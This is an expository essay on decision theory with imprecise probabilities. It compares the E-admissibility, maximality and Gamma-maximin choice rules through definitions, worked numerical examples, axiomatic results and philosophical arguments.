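# E-admissibility, maximality and Gamma-maximin: choosing with a set of probabilities

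## Sets of probabilities and the three choice rules

Standard decision theory represents a person's beliefs by a single probability function and recommends the option with the highest expected utility. Rival theories use a set of probability functions, called a *credal set*, when the evidence does not single one out. The option with the highest expected utility under one function in the set may not have the highest under another, so these theories need a further rule for choosing.

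Three of the best-known rules are E-admissibility, which the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed in the 1970s; maximality, which goes back to the economist Amartya Sen and the statistician Peter Walley; and Gamma-maximin, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived from axioms about preference in 1989. In the standard theory, a person holds one probability function, and a rational choice is always best under it. When the person holds a credal set instead, E-admissibility requires a rational choice to be best under at least one probability in the set, but maximality and Gamma-maximin do not.

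### States, options and expected utility

Start with a finite list of states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. An option assigns a utility to each state: write $f(\omega)$ for the utility that option $f$ yields in state $\omega$. The *menu* $A$ is the set of options available in one decision. Given a probability function $p$, the expected utility of $f$ is the average of its utilities, with each state weighted by its probability:

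$$E_p(f) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, f(\omega)$$

A picnic with utility 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather has expected utility 7 if the probability of rain is 0.3.

To compare the rules, we assume that utilities are exact numbers that already include the person's attitude to risk. We also assume that the choice does not influence which state obtains, so that only $p$ is left unsettled.

### Why someone might hold a set

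A single probability function requires precise probabilities that can be hard to justify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of the claim that the global mean temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone assigns this claim a probability of 0.75, it is hard to see what evidence could favour that number over 0.7497 or 0.75001.

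Thin evidence raises a more serious objection to single probabilities than false precision, which rounding might fix. Compare a coin that has landed heads on about half of a hundred tosses with a coin of unknown bias that nobody has tossed. Someone with a single probability function will probably give heads 0.5 in both cases. Someone with a credal set can keep 0.5 for the tossed coin and admit every value from 0 to 1 for the untossed one. Defenders of single probabilities reply, in an argument also found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that the two states of belief do differ, because one more head would barely change the probability for the tossed coin but would change the other considerably. They are right about that, but expected utility still treats equal bets on the two coins as equally good, so the difference doesn't affect the choice between them.

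Evidence can also conflict. If one witness testifies that a coin favours heads and an equally reliable witness testifies that it favours tails, there may be plenty of evidence but no good reason to settle on one probability. So the width of a credal set does not measure how little someone knows.

Sometimes the set of probabilities comes directly from partial information. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) introduces credal sets this way, using known bounds on the probabilities of some events. A set also arises when someone doesn't know how two events are related. If they give one event probability 0.6 and the other 0.7, they can conclude only that the probability of both occurring is between 0.3 and 0.6.

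In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) build a credal set around each prediction of a neural network, and the set is larger when the training data contain fewer similar cases. In one simulated driving task, a short route led to a crash in about 27% of drives. When the data held few observations of the dangerous stretch and no crash among them, the best single estimate of the crash probability was zero, and even a planner designed to avoid severe losses took the short route. The planner that used a credal set, applying a version of Gamma-maximin to large losses, never crashed. The experiment is evidence for using a set instead of a point estimate, but it did not compare Gamma-maximin with the other two rules, which Löhr and colleagues mention only as alternatives.

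Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, insists on distinguishing two things that a set of probabilities might represent. A person's probability is *imprecise* if they are committed to one probability function but cannot say exactly which. It is *indeterminate* if they are fully clear about their own beliefs but decline to rule out all functions but one. If the probability is merely imprecise, the right choice must be best under some member of the set, because one member is the right one. This argument does not apply to indeterminate probability, which is the subject of the dispute over the three rules.

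### Convexity

In the definitions below, the credal set is *convex*, meaning that if it contains $p$ and $q$, it also contains every weighted average of them. With two states, a convex credal set is an interval of values for the probability of one state.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, Levi requires convexity because he thinks someone torn between $p$ and $q$ should not exclude in advance any potential resolution of the conflict, and he counts the weighted averages as potential resolutions. The same appendix describes a case from Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin that casts doubt on this requirement. A spectator has heard that one of two tennis players is far better than the other, but not which one. The well-supported probabilities for a win by the player who serves first then lie near 0 and near 1, but a convex set that contains them must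 also include all the probabilities in between, which have little support.

A sharper objection to convexity concerns independence. Suppose that $p$ gives each of two events probability 1/3, that $q$ gives each of them 2/3, and that both functions treat the events as independent. Their equal average gives each event 1/2 but gives the pair 5/18, where independence would require 1/4. The average therefore does not treat the events as independent, although $p$ and $q$ both do. Cozman's *Sets of Probability Distributions and Independence* reviews this conflict and the challenge to convexity that Henry Kyburg and Michael Pittarelli based on it. Convexity remains an assumption here because the main comparisons of the rules assume it. Adding averages to a set never changes an option's lowest expected utility or breaks a unanimous preference, so convexity can affect only the verdicts of E-admissibility.

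### The three definitions

Let $K$ be the credal set. The *lower expectation* of an option is the lowest expected utility it has across $K$, and the *upper expectation* is the highest:

$$\underline{E}(f) = \min_{p \in K} E_p(f) \qquad\qquad \overline{E}(f) = \max_{p \in K} E_p(f)$$

Gamma-maximin selects the option with the highest lower expectation. (Γ is a traditional letter for the set of probabilities.) In symbols, $f$ passes if

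$$\underline{E}(f) \ge \underline{E}(g) \quad \text{for every } g \in A$$

In *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2007) compares Gamma-maximin to a game in which nature sees the choice and then picks the member of $K$ that is worst for the chooser. If $K$ contains every probability function, Gamma-maximin becomes ordinary maximin, which evaluates each option only by its worst state.

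E-admissibility ("E" for expectation) asks for a *rationalizing prior*: a single probability in $K$ under which the option has the highest expected utility on the menu, ties included. So $f$ is E-admissible if

$$\text{there is a } p \in K \text{ such that, for every } g \in A, \quad E_p(f) \ge E_p(g)$$

Maximality rejects an option only when some one rival has higher expected utility under every probability in $K$. An option is maximal if the menu contains no such rival. That is the same as requiring that

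$$\text{for every } g \in A \text{ there is a } p \in K \text{ such that} \quad E_p(f) \ge E_p(g)$$

The last two conditions contain the same inequality, with the two quantifiers in opposite order. E-admissibility requires a single probability under which $f$ has at least as high an expectation as every rival, whereas maximality allows a different probability for each rival. An option is therefore maximal but not E-admissible if it matches or beats each rival under some probability in the set, but does not match or beat all of them under any single one.

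A choice rule *permits* every option it does not rule out, and *requires* an option only when it permits no other. E-admissibility and maximality often permit several options. Gamma-maximin gives each option a number that does not depend on the rest of the menu and picks the option with the highest number, so it requires one option unless several tie for the highest.

### An example on which all three disagree

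Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, give a menu of three options on which the three rules give different answers. With two states, $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$, option $f$ pays 1 in $\omega_1$ and 0 in $\omega_2$, option $g$ pays 0 in $\omega_1$ and 1 in $\omega_2$, and option $h$ pays 0.4 in both. In the credal set, the probability of $\omega_1$ takes every value from 0.25 to 0.75 inclusive.

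If $\omega_1$ has probability $x$, the expected utility of $f$ is $x$, that of $g$ is $1-x$, and that of $h$ is 0.4 whatever $x$ is.

| Probability of $\omega_1$ | $f$ | $g$ | $h$ | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.4 | $g$ |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.4 | $g$ |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.4 | $f$ and $g$ |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $f$ |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4 | $f$ |

Gamma-maximin requires $h$. The lower expectations of $f$ and $g$ are both 0.25, and that of $h$ is 0.4.

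E-admissibility permits $f$ and $g$ and rejects $h$. Any $x$ of at least 0.5 is a rationalizing prior for $f$, and any $x$ of at most 0.5 is one for $g$. For $h$ to be best, 0.4 would have to be at least $x$ and at least $1-x$, so $x$ would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6, which is impossible. Widening the credal set would not make $h$ E-admissible, because the larger of $x$ and $1-x$ is always at least 0.5.

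Maximality permits all three. At 0.35 option $h$ does better than $f$, and at 0.65 it does better than $g$, so neither rival beats it throughout the set. The two probabilities that protect $h$ are different, and that is exactly what E-admissibility does not accept. (A fair coin toss between $f$ and $g$ would have expected utility 0.5 under every probability and so beat $h$ outright, but the menu does not include it.)

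The example does not depend on the exact payoff of 0.4, though it does depend on a wide credal set. Suppose $h$ pays a constant $c$ instead. If $c$ is below 0.25, $f$ has higher expected utility than $h$ under every probability in the set, and all three rules reject $h$. If $c$ is 0.5 or more, $h$ has a rationalizing prior at $x = 0.5$. The conflict arises when $c$ is at least 0.25 but below 0.5, where maximality permits $h$ and E-admissibility forbids it. Gamma-maximin requires $h$ throughout this range except at 0.25, where the three options tie. If the interval is narrowed to 0.45–0.55, the lower expectations of $f$ and $g$ rise to 0.45, so all three rules reject the 0.4 option and permit exactly $f$ and $g$.

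### Which verdicts imply which

The disagreements are limited. Suppose the credal set is closed, meaning it contains its boundary, as the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 inclusive does.

Every E-admissible option is maximal. If $f$ has a rationalizing prior $p$, no rival has higher expected utility than $f$ under $p$, so no rival has higher expected utility than $f$ under every probability in the set.

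Every option that Gamma-maximin selects is maximal too. Suppose that Gamma-maximin selects $f$ although some rival $g$ has higher expected utility under every member of $K$. Because $K$ is closed, $g$ reaches its lower expectation at some member $q$. Then

$$\underline{E}(f) \le E_q(f) < E_q(g) = \underline{E}(g)$$

so $g$ has the higher lower expectation, and Gamma-maximin would not have selected $f$. This is the step that needs a closed set, since on an open one $g$ might never reach its lowest value.

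The converse of each implication is false, and neither E-admissibility nor Gamma-maximin implies the other. In the example, $f$ is E-admissible but Gamma-maximin rejects it, and Gamma-maximin chooses $h$, which is not E-admissible.

E-admissibility and maximality agree on a menu of two options, because with a single rival, finding one probability that works against all rivals is the same as finding a separate probability for each. So $h$ is E-admissible against $f$ alone and against $g$ alone, but not when both are on the menu. Gamma-maximin can differ from the other two rules even on two options. Between $f$ and $h$, it requires $h$, while the others permit either.

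Troffaes proves these inclusions in a more general form and gives a larger example with no symmetry. The example has six options and a coin whose probability of heads can be anything from 0.28 to 0.70.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | E-admissible | Maximal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | yes | yes |
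| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | no | no |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | no | yes |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | no | no |

Gamma-maximin requires option 5, the sure 2.35, so it again requires an option with no rationalizing prior. Option 5 falls short by only a small margin. The expected value of its best rival is lowest when the probability of heads is 0.4, where options 2 and 3 are both worth 2.4. Option 5 also matters for maximality, which rules out option 4 because option 5 beats it under every probability in the set. No other option does. E-admissibility also rules out option 4, although it does not permit option 5.

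The inclusions depend on how maximality is defined, and authors define it differently. Bradley, in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, excludes an option if a rival is at least as good under every probability and better under some. For example, suppose a coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and one bet pays 1 if the next toss lands heads while another pays 1 if the next ten tosses all do. The ten-toss bet is worse unless the coin is certain to land heads or certain to land tails, so Bradley's definition excludes it. In those two cases the bets tie, which makes the ten-toss bet E-admissible. Gamma-maximin also permits it, because both bets have lower expectation 0. An option can therefore pass either of those rules and still fail Bradley's stricter version of maximality. Walley's version adds a weaker condition, which also excludes an option if some rival does at least as well in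 every state and better in at least one. Schervish and colleagues treat that as a minor difference, and it does not affect the results for $f$, $g$ and $h$.

### What the rules share

If the credal set has only one member, all three rules reduce to maximizing expected utility, which is why Schervish and colleagues describe them as extensions of the standard theory. With only one probability function, an option's lower expectation is its expected utility, and "some probability in the set" and "every probability in the set" refer to the same function.

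All three rules also protect against a Dutch book, a package of bets that loses money whatever happens. A classic argument for having probabilities at all is that someone whose betting prices violate the probability axioms will accept such a package. A bet is *favourable* under a rule if the rule requires taking it when the only alternative is doing nothing, which is worth 0. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under each of the three rules, no finite package of favourable bets can produce a sure loss, even without a single probability function.

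To prove this, suppose the bets in a package add up to a negative amount in every state, and pick any probability $p$ in the credal set. The package's expected utility under $p$ is negative and equals the sum of the bets' expected utilities, so at least one bet has negative expected utility under $p$. Doing nothing is better than that bet under $p$, so E-admissibility and maximality at least permit doing nothing. Gamma-maximin rejects the bet because its lower expectation is below 0. The bet is therefore not favourable under any of the three rules.

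The options $f$ and $g$ illustrate this protection against sure loss. A person with the credal set from 0.25 to 0.75 finds it favourable to buy either option at any price below 0.25 and to sell it at any price above 0.75. Buying both costs less than 0.5 and returns exactly 1 in either state, while selling both brings in more than 1.5 and pays out exactly 1. Between 0.25 and 0.75 neither buying nor selling is favourable, and this gap prevents a sure loss. The guarantee covers only bets that the person takes up because each is favourable by itself, and it does not rule out passing up a sure gain. All three rules provide it, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another.

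## The case for E-admissibility

The argument for E-admissibility starts from what it means to be undecided between probabilities. Levi (1982), in *Ignorance, Probability and Rational Choice*, calls a probability function *permissible* for a person if they have not ruled out using it to calculate expected utilities. Someone with one permissible function must choose an option that is best under it. Someone undecided between several can use any of them, so expected utility gives no reason to exclude an option that is best under at least one. Levi forbids options that are best under none of them.

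Levi compares choosing an option with believing a proposition. Just as nobody should accept a proposition after ruling out that it could be true, nobody should accept an option when each probability function they are still willing to use gives some other option a higher expected utility.

### Suspense without a true probability

It is tempting to think of the functions in a credal set as rival hypotheses, one of which is correct. Levi thinks this is a mistake, and he uses Gärdenfors and Sahlin's tennis spectator to show why. Suppose she is torn between 0.9 and 0.1 as the probability that the first player wins. If these were hypotheses, she could assign them probabilities of their own, say $x$ and $1-x$. Her probability for a win would then be

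$$0.9x + 0.1(1-x)$$

This is a single number, and unless $x$ is 0 or 1 it differs from both 0.9 and 0.1. So she would have to calculate with a value she had supposedly excluded. If $x$ is 0 or 1, she was never undecided. She could decline to settle on a value for $x$, but then the same problem arises for the probabilities of the different values of $x$. Levi concludes that permissible functions are neither true nor false, and that a person who drops one takes no risk of error.

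Claims about chance, such as a claim about a coin's bias, can be true or false. But someone who doesn't know a chance can still have a precise probability. If the spectator knew that the players' abilities came from a random process that favoured neither of them, she should give the first player a 0.5 probability of winning, even without knowing how good either one is.

Levi therefore cannot use the easy defense of E-admissibility available to someone whose probability is merely imprecise, and has to argue for the rule directly.

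One of Levi's arguments concerns three options for the tennis match. The first pays 55 if the first player wins and −45 otherwise, the second pays −46 if the first player wins and 54 otherwise, and the third pays 0 either way. The spectator knows nothing about the chance of a win and admits every probability. Gärdenfors and Sahlin, who favour a version of Gamma-maximin, recommend the third option. Levi objects that if she knew the chance, whatever it was, she would refuse that option, because one of the other two always has positive expected utility.

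I don't think this argument settles the matter, because a parallel argument would reject an option that has the highest expected utility. Suppose one bet pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, a second bet pays the reverse, and a third option pays 0.6 for certain. Anyone who knew how the coin had landed would refuse the 0.6, but for someone who doesn't know, its expected utility is higher than the 0.5 of either bet.

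Levi can answer that some permissible probability supports the 0.6 and none supports the spectator's third option, but this answer relies on the principle in dispute.

A second argument is against maximality. Levi compares two menus for someone who admits every probability for the first of two states. On the first menu, one bet pays 55 in the first state and −45 in the second, another pays −45 and 55, and refusing both pays 0. The second menu is the same except that the gains are 45 and the losses 55. At probability 0.5, each bet is worth 5 on the first menu and −5 on the second. Refusing is therefore optimal at some probability on the second menu but at none on the first, so E-admissibility permits it only on the second. Maximality permits all three options on both menus, because it depends only on whether one option beats another at every probability in the set, and not on the size of the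 difference. Levi objects that this discards information about utilities that the person has and cares about.

### From Good and Savage to Levi

The rule is older than Levi's defence of it. Troffaes traces it to a 1952 paper by the statistician I. J. Good. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty* (2010), also find it in Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where Savage dismisses one option in a decision problem as "superfluous". They read the passage as endorsing the choice of only those options that are best under some member of a convex set of probabilities.

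Neither Savage nor Good shared Levi's view of belief. According to Levi, Savage held that an ideally rational person has one probability function, and Good, in a 1962 paper, treated people as if their minds contained definite probabilities that their explicit judgments only partly reveal. On such a view, a set of probabilities is just an imprecise description of a single probability function.

Levi set out his theory in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) and at greater length in *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980). There he still allowed maximality in special cases. He later withdrew that concession after criticism from Teddy Seidenfeld, and insisted on E-admissibility whatever further criteria a person uses.

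### Rejected options and their mixtures

Another argument for E-admissibility is structural and doesn't depend on Levi's account of suspense. In the earlier menu, $f$ pays 1 in the first state and 0 in the second, $g$ pays 0 in the first and 1 in the second, and $h$ pays 0.4 in both. The probability of the first state is between 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose the menu also includes $f'$, which pays 0.1 less than $f$ in each state, and $g'$, which pays 0.1 less than $g$ in each state. All three rules reject $f'$ and $g'$.

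Now toss a fair coin between $f'$ and $g'$. In either state, the expected utility of this mixture is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.1) = 0.4$$

which is exactly what $h$ pays. So maximality permits, and Gamma-maximin requires, an option equivalent to a coin toss between two options that the same rule rejects.

E-admissibility never rejects two options while allowing a mixture of them. If it rejects both, then under each probability in the set the best option on the menu has a higher expected utility than either. The mixture's expected utility lies between theirs, so that best option also beats the mixture.

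E-admissibility also satisfies *independence*: mixing every option on a menu with the same further option, at the same odds, makes no difference to which ones the rule permits. If each option $f$ gives way to a mixture that yields $f$ with probability $\alpha$ and a fixed option $o$ otherwise, its expected utility under $p$ becomes

$$\alpha E_p(f) + (1-\alpha)E_p(o)$$

The second term is the same for every option, so each $p$ ranks the mixtures just as it ranked the originals.

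Gamma-maximin violates independence. Between $f$ and $h$ it requires choosing $h$, as before. But when each is mixed half and half with $g$, the mixture of $f$ and $g$ has expectation 0.5 under every probability, while the mixture of $h$ and $g$ has a lower expectation of 0.325. Gamma-maximin then requires choosing the mixture of $f$ and $g$.

E-admissibility keeps independence but does not give a complete ordering of the options. When $f$ and $h$ are the only two options, it permits both without ranking them as equally good. If they were equally good, adding 0.01 to both payoffs of $f$ would make it better than $h$, but the rule still permits both after this improvement. Gamma-maximin ranks all options on one scale and gives up independence. Which loss is worse depends partly on how each rule performs over a series of choices. Seidenfeld has a separate argument, based on such series, against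 giving up independence.

### What the axioms assume and prove

Seidenfeld and colleagues ask which conditions on choices lead to E-admissibility. Their options yield, in each of finitely many states, a lottery over prizes with known odds. They impose four groups of axioms:

- Adding options to a menu never makes a rejected option acceptable, and neither does deleting other rejected options.
- Choices satisfy independence. They also satisfy *mixing*: if the rule rejects an option when all mixtures of the menu are available, it rejects that option when they are not.
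- Choices satisfy a continuity condition, which prevents abrupt reversals in the limit of a sequence of menus.
- Replacing an option with one that is at least as good in every state does not rescue any other rejected option, and nor does removing an option when one at least as good in every state remains.

Any rule that permits exactly the options that are best under some member of a set of probabilities, with a fixed utility scale, satisfies all four axioms. Conversely, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that any rule satisfying the axioms corresponds to a set of pairs of a probability function and a utility function, but the utility of a prize may vary a little from state to state. They call such utilities almost state-independent, meaning that for any margin, however small, some pair in the set keeps the variation within that margin, except on states whose total probability is also within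 it. E-admissibility as defined here fixes utilities in advance, so deriving it from the axioms requires a further condition that excludes this variation.

De Bock (2020), in *Archimedean Choice Functions*, obtains an exact result by starting from options whose payoffs are already utilities. He takes rejecting an option to mean that the person is convinced that something else on the menu is better, even if they cannot say what. One option is better than another, in his sense, if the person would pay some positive price to swap the second for the first. A few principles about such swaps, such as that a sure gain is worth having and that combining two desirable swaps gives a third, lead to a class of rules that he calls Archimedean. This class contains both E-admissibility and maximality, and one additional axiom separates them:

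| Added to the Archimedean conditions | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| Mixing | E-admissibility for some set of probabilities |
| Choices from pairs determine all other choices | Maximality for some set of probabilities |
| Both | Expected utility with a single probability |

The set need not be closed or convex, so the result covers someone who is sure only that a coin is not fair.

In De Bock's version, mixing means that if some positive combination of swaps is desirable, at least one of the swaps is desirable by itself. Swapping $h$ for $f$ changes the payoffs by 0.6 and −0.4, and swapping it for $g$ changes them by −0.4 and 0.6. Together, these changes give a sure gain of 0.2. Mixing therefore implies that $f$ or $g$ is better than $h$, so the person should reject $h$ even without knowing which. Maximality rejects $h$ only if one particular rival is better.

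So the case for E-admissibility over maximality depends on the mixing axiom, which Bradley finds odd. He asks why, if the mixtures are not available, it should matter that an option would fail if they were. The axiomatizations assume mixing, so they can't be used to answer his objection.

An example from Seidenfeld and colleagues offers some independent support. A patient may be allergic to something. Treatment 1 has utility 1 if the patient is not allergic and 0 otherwise, and treatment 2 has the reverse. A third plan gives treatment 1 if the day is cloudy and treatment 2 if it is sunny, with 0.01 subtracted from the utility. Two experts regard the allergy and the weather as independent. The first assigns probability 0.4 to an allergy and 0.2 to sunshine, and the second assigns 0.6 and 0.8.

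| Expected utility | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Weather plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Second expert | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Equal average of the two | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Paying to have a medical treatment chosen according to irrelevant weather looks foolish, and each expert would reject the plan. E-admissibility also rules it out if the credal set contains only the two experts' probability functions. Maximality permits it because neither treatment has higher expected utility than the plan under both functions, and Gamma-maximin requires it.

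But the example also counts against Levi's own version of the rule. Levi requires the set to be convex, so it must include the average of the two functions. Under that average, the two events are not independent and the weather plan is best. Seidenfeld and colleagues allow sets that are not convex, and their argument depends on allowing them.

De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, turn the example into a general requirement that a person should never pay, however little, to have an irrelevant event determine which of two bets they take. They show that this requirement has very strong consequences, and suggest that it might be used to argue for mixing and so for E-admissibility. The requirement gives mixing a motivation from outside the axioms. A defender of maximality could still object that the weather serves as a randomizing device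 in the example, so anyone who doubts the relevance of mixtures may doubt this requirement too.

### Testing an option

In practice, a person who wants to apply E-admissibility needs a way to find out whether an option has a rationalizing prior. When linear inequalities describe the credal set, as they do when it comes from bounds on probabilities or expected utilities, a linear program can settle the question. To test $f$ on a menu $A$, look for numbers $p(\omega)$ that are at least 0, add up to 1, satisfy the inequalities for the credal set, and also satisfy

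$$\sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\,[f(\omega) - g(\omega)] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } g \in A$$

If such numbers exist, they are a rationalizing prior for $f$; otherwise, $f$ is not E-admissible. Another option may be E-admissible with a different prior.

Troffaes's six-option example shows how the test works. Let $q$ be the probability of heads, between 0.28 and 0.70. Option 3 pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected payoff is $2+q$. It does at least as well as option 1 when $q$ is at most 2/3, and at least as well as option 2 when $q$ is at least 0.4. The other options don't narrow this range, so option 3 maximizes expected payoff for any $q$ from 0.4 to 2/3 and passes the test. Option 5 pays 2.35 either way. It does at least as well as option 3 only if $q$ is at most 0.35, and at least as well as option 2 only if $q$ is at least 0.4125. No probability meets both conditions, so option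 5 fails.

For a menu of $n$ options, Troffaes counts $n$ linear programs for E-admissibility, one per option, and $n^2 - n$ comparisons for maximality, one per ordered pair of options. Each comparison is also a linear program, so 100 options require 100 programs for E-admissibility and 9,900 for maximality. The difference in computing time is smaller than these counts suggest, because each program for E-admissibility has about $n$ extra constraints, one for each rival option.

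Neither rule permits an option whose upper expectation is below the lower expectation of some rival, so a quick first step is to discard all such options. This requires calculating the lower and upper expectation of every option, which takes $2n$ programs. In the six-option example, it removes option 4, which is worth at most 2.30, while option 5 is always worth 2.35.

The method depends on linear constraints. Independence between two events is not a linear constraint on the probabilities, so someone who drops convexity to avoid the weather plan generally cannot use this simple test.

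### Choosing the safest E-admissible option

E-admissibility often permits several options, so Levi adds a second stage for choosing among them. He assigns each option a *security level*, based on how badly it could turn out, and recommends the E-admissible option with the highest level. The level might be the option's worst payoff or its lowest expected utility. Levi thinks rationality does not require either one, and that the choice expresses a person's values.

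Suppose the spectator's probability for a win by the first player ranges from 3/8 to 5/8, and someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if that player wins. At a price between 3/8 and 5/8, buying and refusing are both E-admissible. Buying could lose her the whole price and refusing costs nothing, so if she measures security by the worst payoff, she should refuse at the second stage.

Levi denies that this appeal to security is pessimism, although it can look like it. A pessimist assigns a high probability to bad outcomes. The person in Levi's theory considers security only when their beliefs can't narrow down the choice any further, and does so without changing their credal set.

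Levi's theory differs from Gamma-maximin because of the order of its two stages. Gamma-maximin selects an option with the highest lower expectation from the whole menu, whereas Levi first restricts the menu to options that have a rationalizing prior and then applies the same criterion. The main objection to his theory also arises from this order.

### The objection from contraction consistency

*Contraction consistency* requires that if a rule permits an option from a menu, it also permits that option from any smaller menu that contains it. Bradley illustrates it with a diner who chooses chicken from a menu of fish, steak and chicken, hears that the fish has run out, and switches to steak. The switch seems odd because the diner was not going to order the fish.

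E-admissibility by itself satisfies the condition. If an option is best on a large menu under some probability, it is still best under that probability after some of its rivals have gone. Adding the second stage breaks this guarantee. Take three bets on a coin whose probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1:

| Option | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Best of the three when heads has probability |
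|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 10 | 0 | 0 | at least 8/19 |
| $u$ | 3 | 3 | 3 | never |
| $v$ | −1 | 8 | −1 | at most 8/19 |

When only $t$ and $u$ are available, both are E-admissible, because $t$ is best if heads has probability at least 0.3 and $u$ is best if it has at most 0.3. The second stage then selects $u$, which guarantees 3, while $t$ could pay 0. Adding $v$ makes $u$ inadmissible, because $v$ is better than both under every probability that makes $u$ better than $t$. The second stage now selects $t$, which is safer than $v$. So adding $v$ switches the person's choice from $u$ to $t$, even though they don't choose $v$.

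Gärdenfors and Sahlin pressed this objection with a similar example. Levi replies that it confuses being admissible with being best. In his theory, choosing $u$ over $t$ does not show that $u$ is better, so choosing $t$ over $u$ from the larger menu is not inconsistent. The two options are not comparable in expected utility on either menu, and $u$ is the safest on both. But $u$ passes the first test only on the smaller menu, because passing depends on what else is available. Levi holds that insisting on contraction consistency assumes that choices must reveal a ranking, which he denies.

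The reply does clear him of holding contradictory preferences, but it is less convincing as a defence of his behaviour. A person who cares enough about safety to take the sure 3 over $t$ gives it up for a bet that may pay nothing because a third, even riskier bet is available, although the coin and the payoffs of $t$ and $u$ have not changed.

Levi can fall back on E-admissibility alone, because he does not regard the second stage as obligatory and allows other secondary criteria in its place. Someone who stops at E-admissibility keeps contraction consistency but loses union consistency, its counterpart for combining menus, which the case for maximality draws on. They also get less guidance, since the rule permits either $t$ or $u$ when both are available and gives no further help to a person who wants to play safe.

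## The case for maximality

Defenders of E-admissibility judge an option against the whole menu at once. The case for maximality starts with just two options and asks when someone has enough reason to prefer one to the other. On the view associated with Sen and Walley, they need unanimity. A person prefers $f$ to $g$ only if $f$ has higher expected utility under every probability in the credal set:

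$$f \succ g \quad \text{if and only if} \quad E_p(f) > E_p(g) \ \text{ for every } p \in K$$

The person should then avoid an option only if they prefer another available option to it. Sen defended this rule for incomplete preferences in general, and Walley applied it to sets of probabilities.

Bradley, drawing on Sen, explains why the standard can't be higher than maximality. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option, and *maximal* if no other option is better. When a person can rank all the options, the optimal and maximal options are the same. When there are only two options and they are not comparable, both are maximal but neither is optimal, so a person who insisted on an optimal option would have nothing to choose.

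In the earlier example, where $f$ and $h$ each do better under some probabilities, the person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) counts someone as indifferent only if the two expected utilities are equal under every probability in the set.

Permitted options need not be equally good, so adding a new option can rule out one of them and not another. Suppose one bet pays 10 if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, and another pays 10 if it lands tails. Maximality permits both. Now add a bet that pays 11 on heads and 1 on tails. It beats the heads bet under every probability, so the heads bet is no longer permitted. The tails bet still is, because it is better than the new bet if heads is improbable. Bradley compares this to an example from the economist Robert Sugden, in which the faster of two racing cars wins a head-to-head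 race, but the more manoeuvrable one wins when there are other cars on the track. The cars are good in different ways, so adding competitors can hurt one and not the other.

Bradley therefore reads the rule negatively, as identifying options to reject but not endorsing the rest. A vegetarian who crosses out every meat dish on a menu has not said that the remaining dishes are equally good. On this reading, maximality is a minimum standard. Any rule that respects unanimous preferences can permit only maximal options, so anyone who favours a stricter rule of this kind already accepts all of maximality's rejections and needs an argument for the additional ones.

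### Preference under deep uncertainty

Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges special experiences for critically ill children, which cost about $7,500 each on average. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets, and the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that it saves a young child's life for about $4,500. If only these immediate effects mattered, the bed nets would be better under any reasonable probability.

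But someone who cares about all the consequences of a donation must also consider the long run. Saving children might increase the population, or decrease it if parents respond by having fewer children, and studies disagree about how far births fall. A larger population could damage the environment and could also speed up innovation. Either effect might slightly change the risk of human extinction, and Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Tiny differences in probability can therefore outweigh the immediate benefit. Mogensen concludes that a reasonable credal set will probably include a function that favours Make-A-Wish, in which case maximality permits either donation. He admits that he cannot prove this and relies on the intuition that our evidence about the far future is poor enough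 to justify such a wide set.

Maximality appeals to Mogensen mainly because it does not impose a preference where the person has none. Any rule that compares options in pairs and respects unanimity, but goes beyond it, must sometimes require a person to prefer an option that is no better than its rival under some probability they still take seriously.

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) defends maximality on similar grounds, as the natural extension of expected utility to a person who suspends judgment. Each probability function in the set is one way of weighing the evidence, and the person has no sufficient reason to settle on any of them. Averaging the functions, with more weight on the ones that seem more plausible, would require choosing weights, and DiGiovanni argues that the person is often just as unable to settle on those.

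Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because they depend on how one describes the possibilities. DiGiovanni uses an example from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen about a factory that makes cubes with side lengths between 0 and 1. If every side length is equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most 1/2 is 1/2. But if every face area is equally likely, that probability is 1/4, because a side of 1/2 gives a face area of 1/4. Nothing in the description of the factory favours one calculation over the other.

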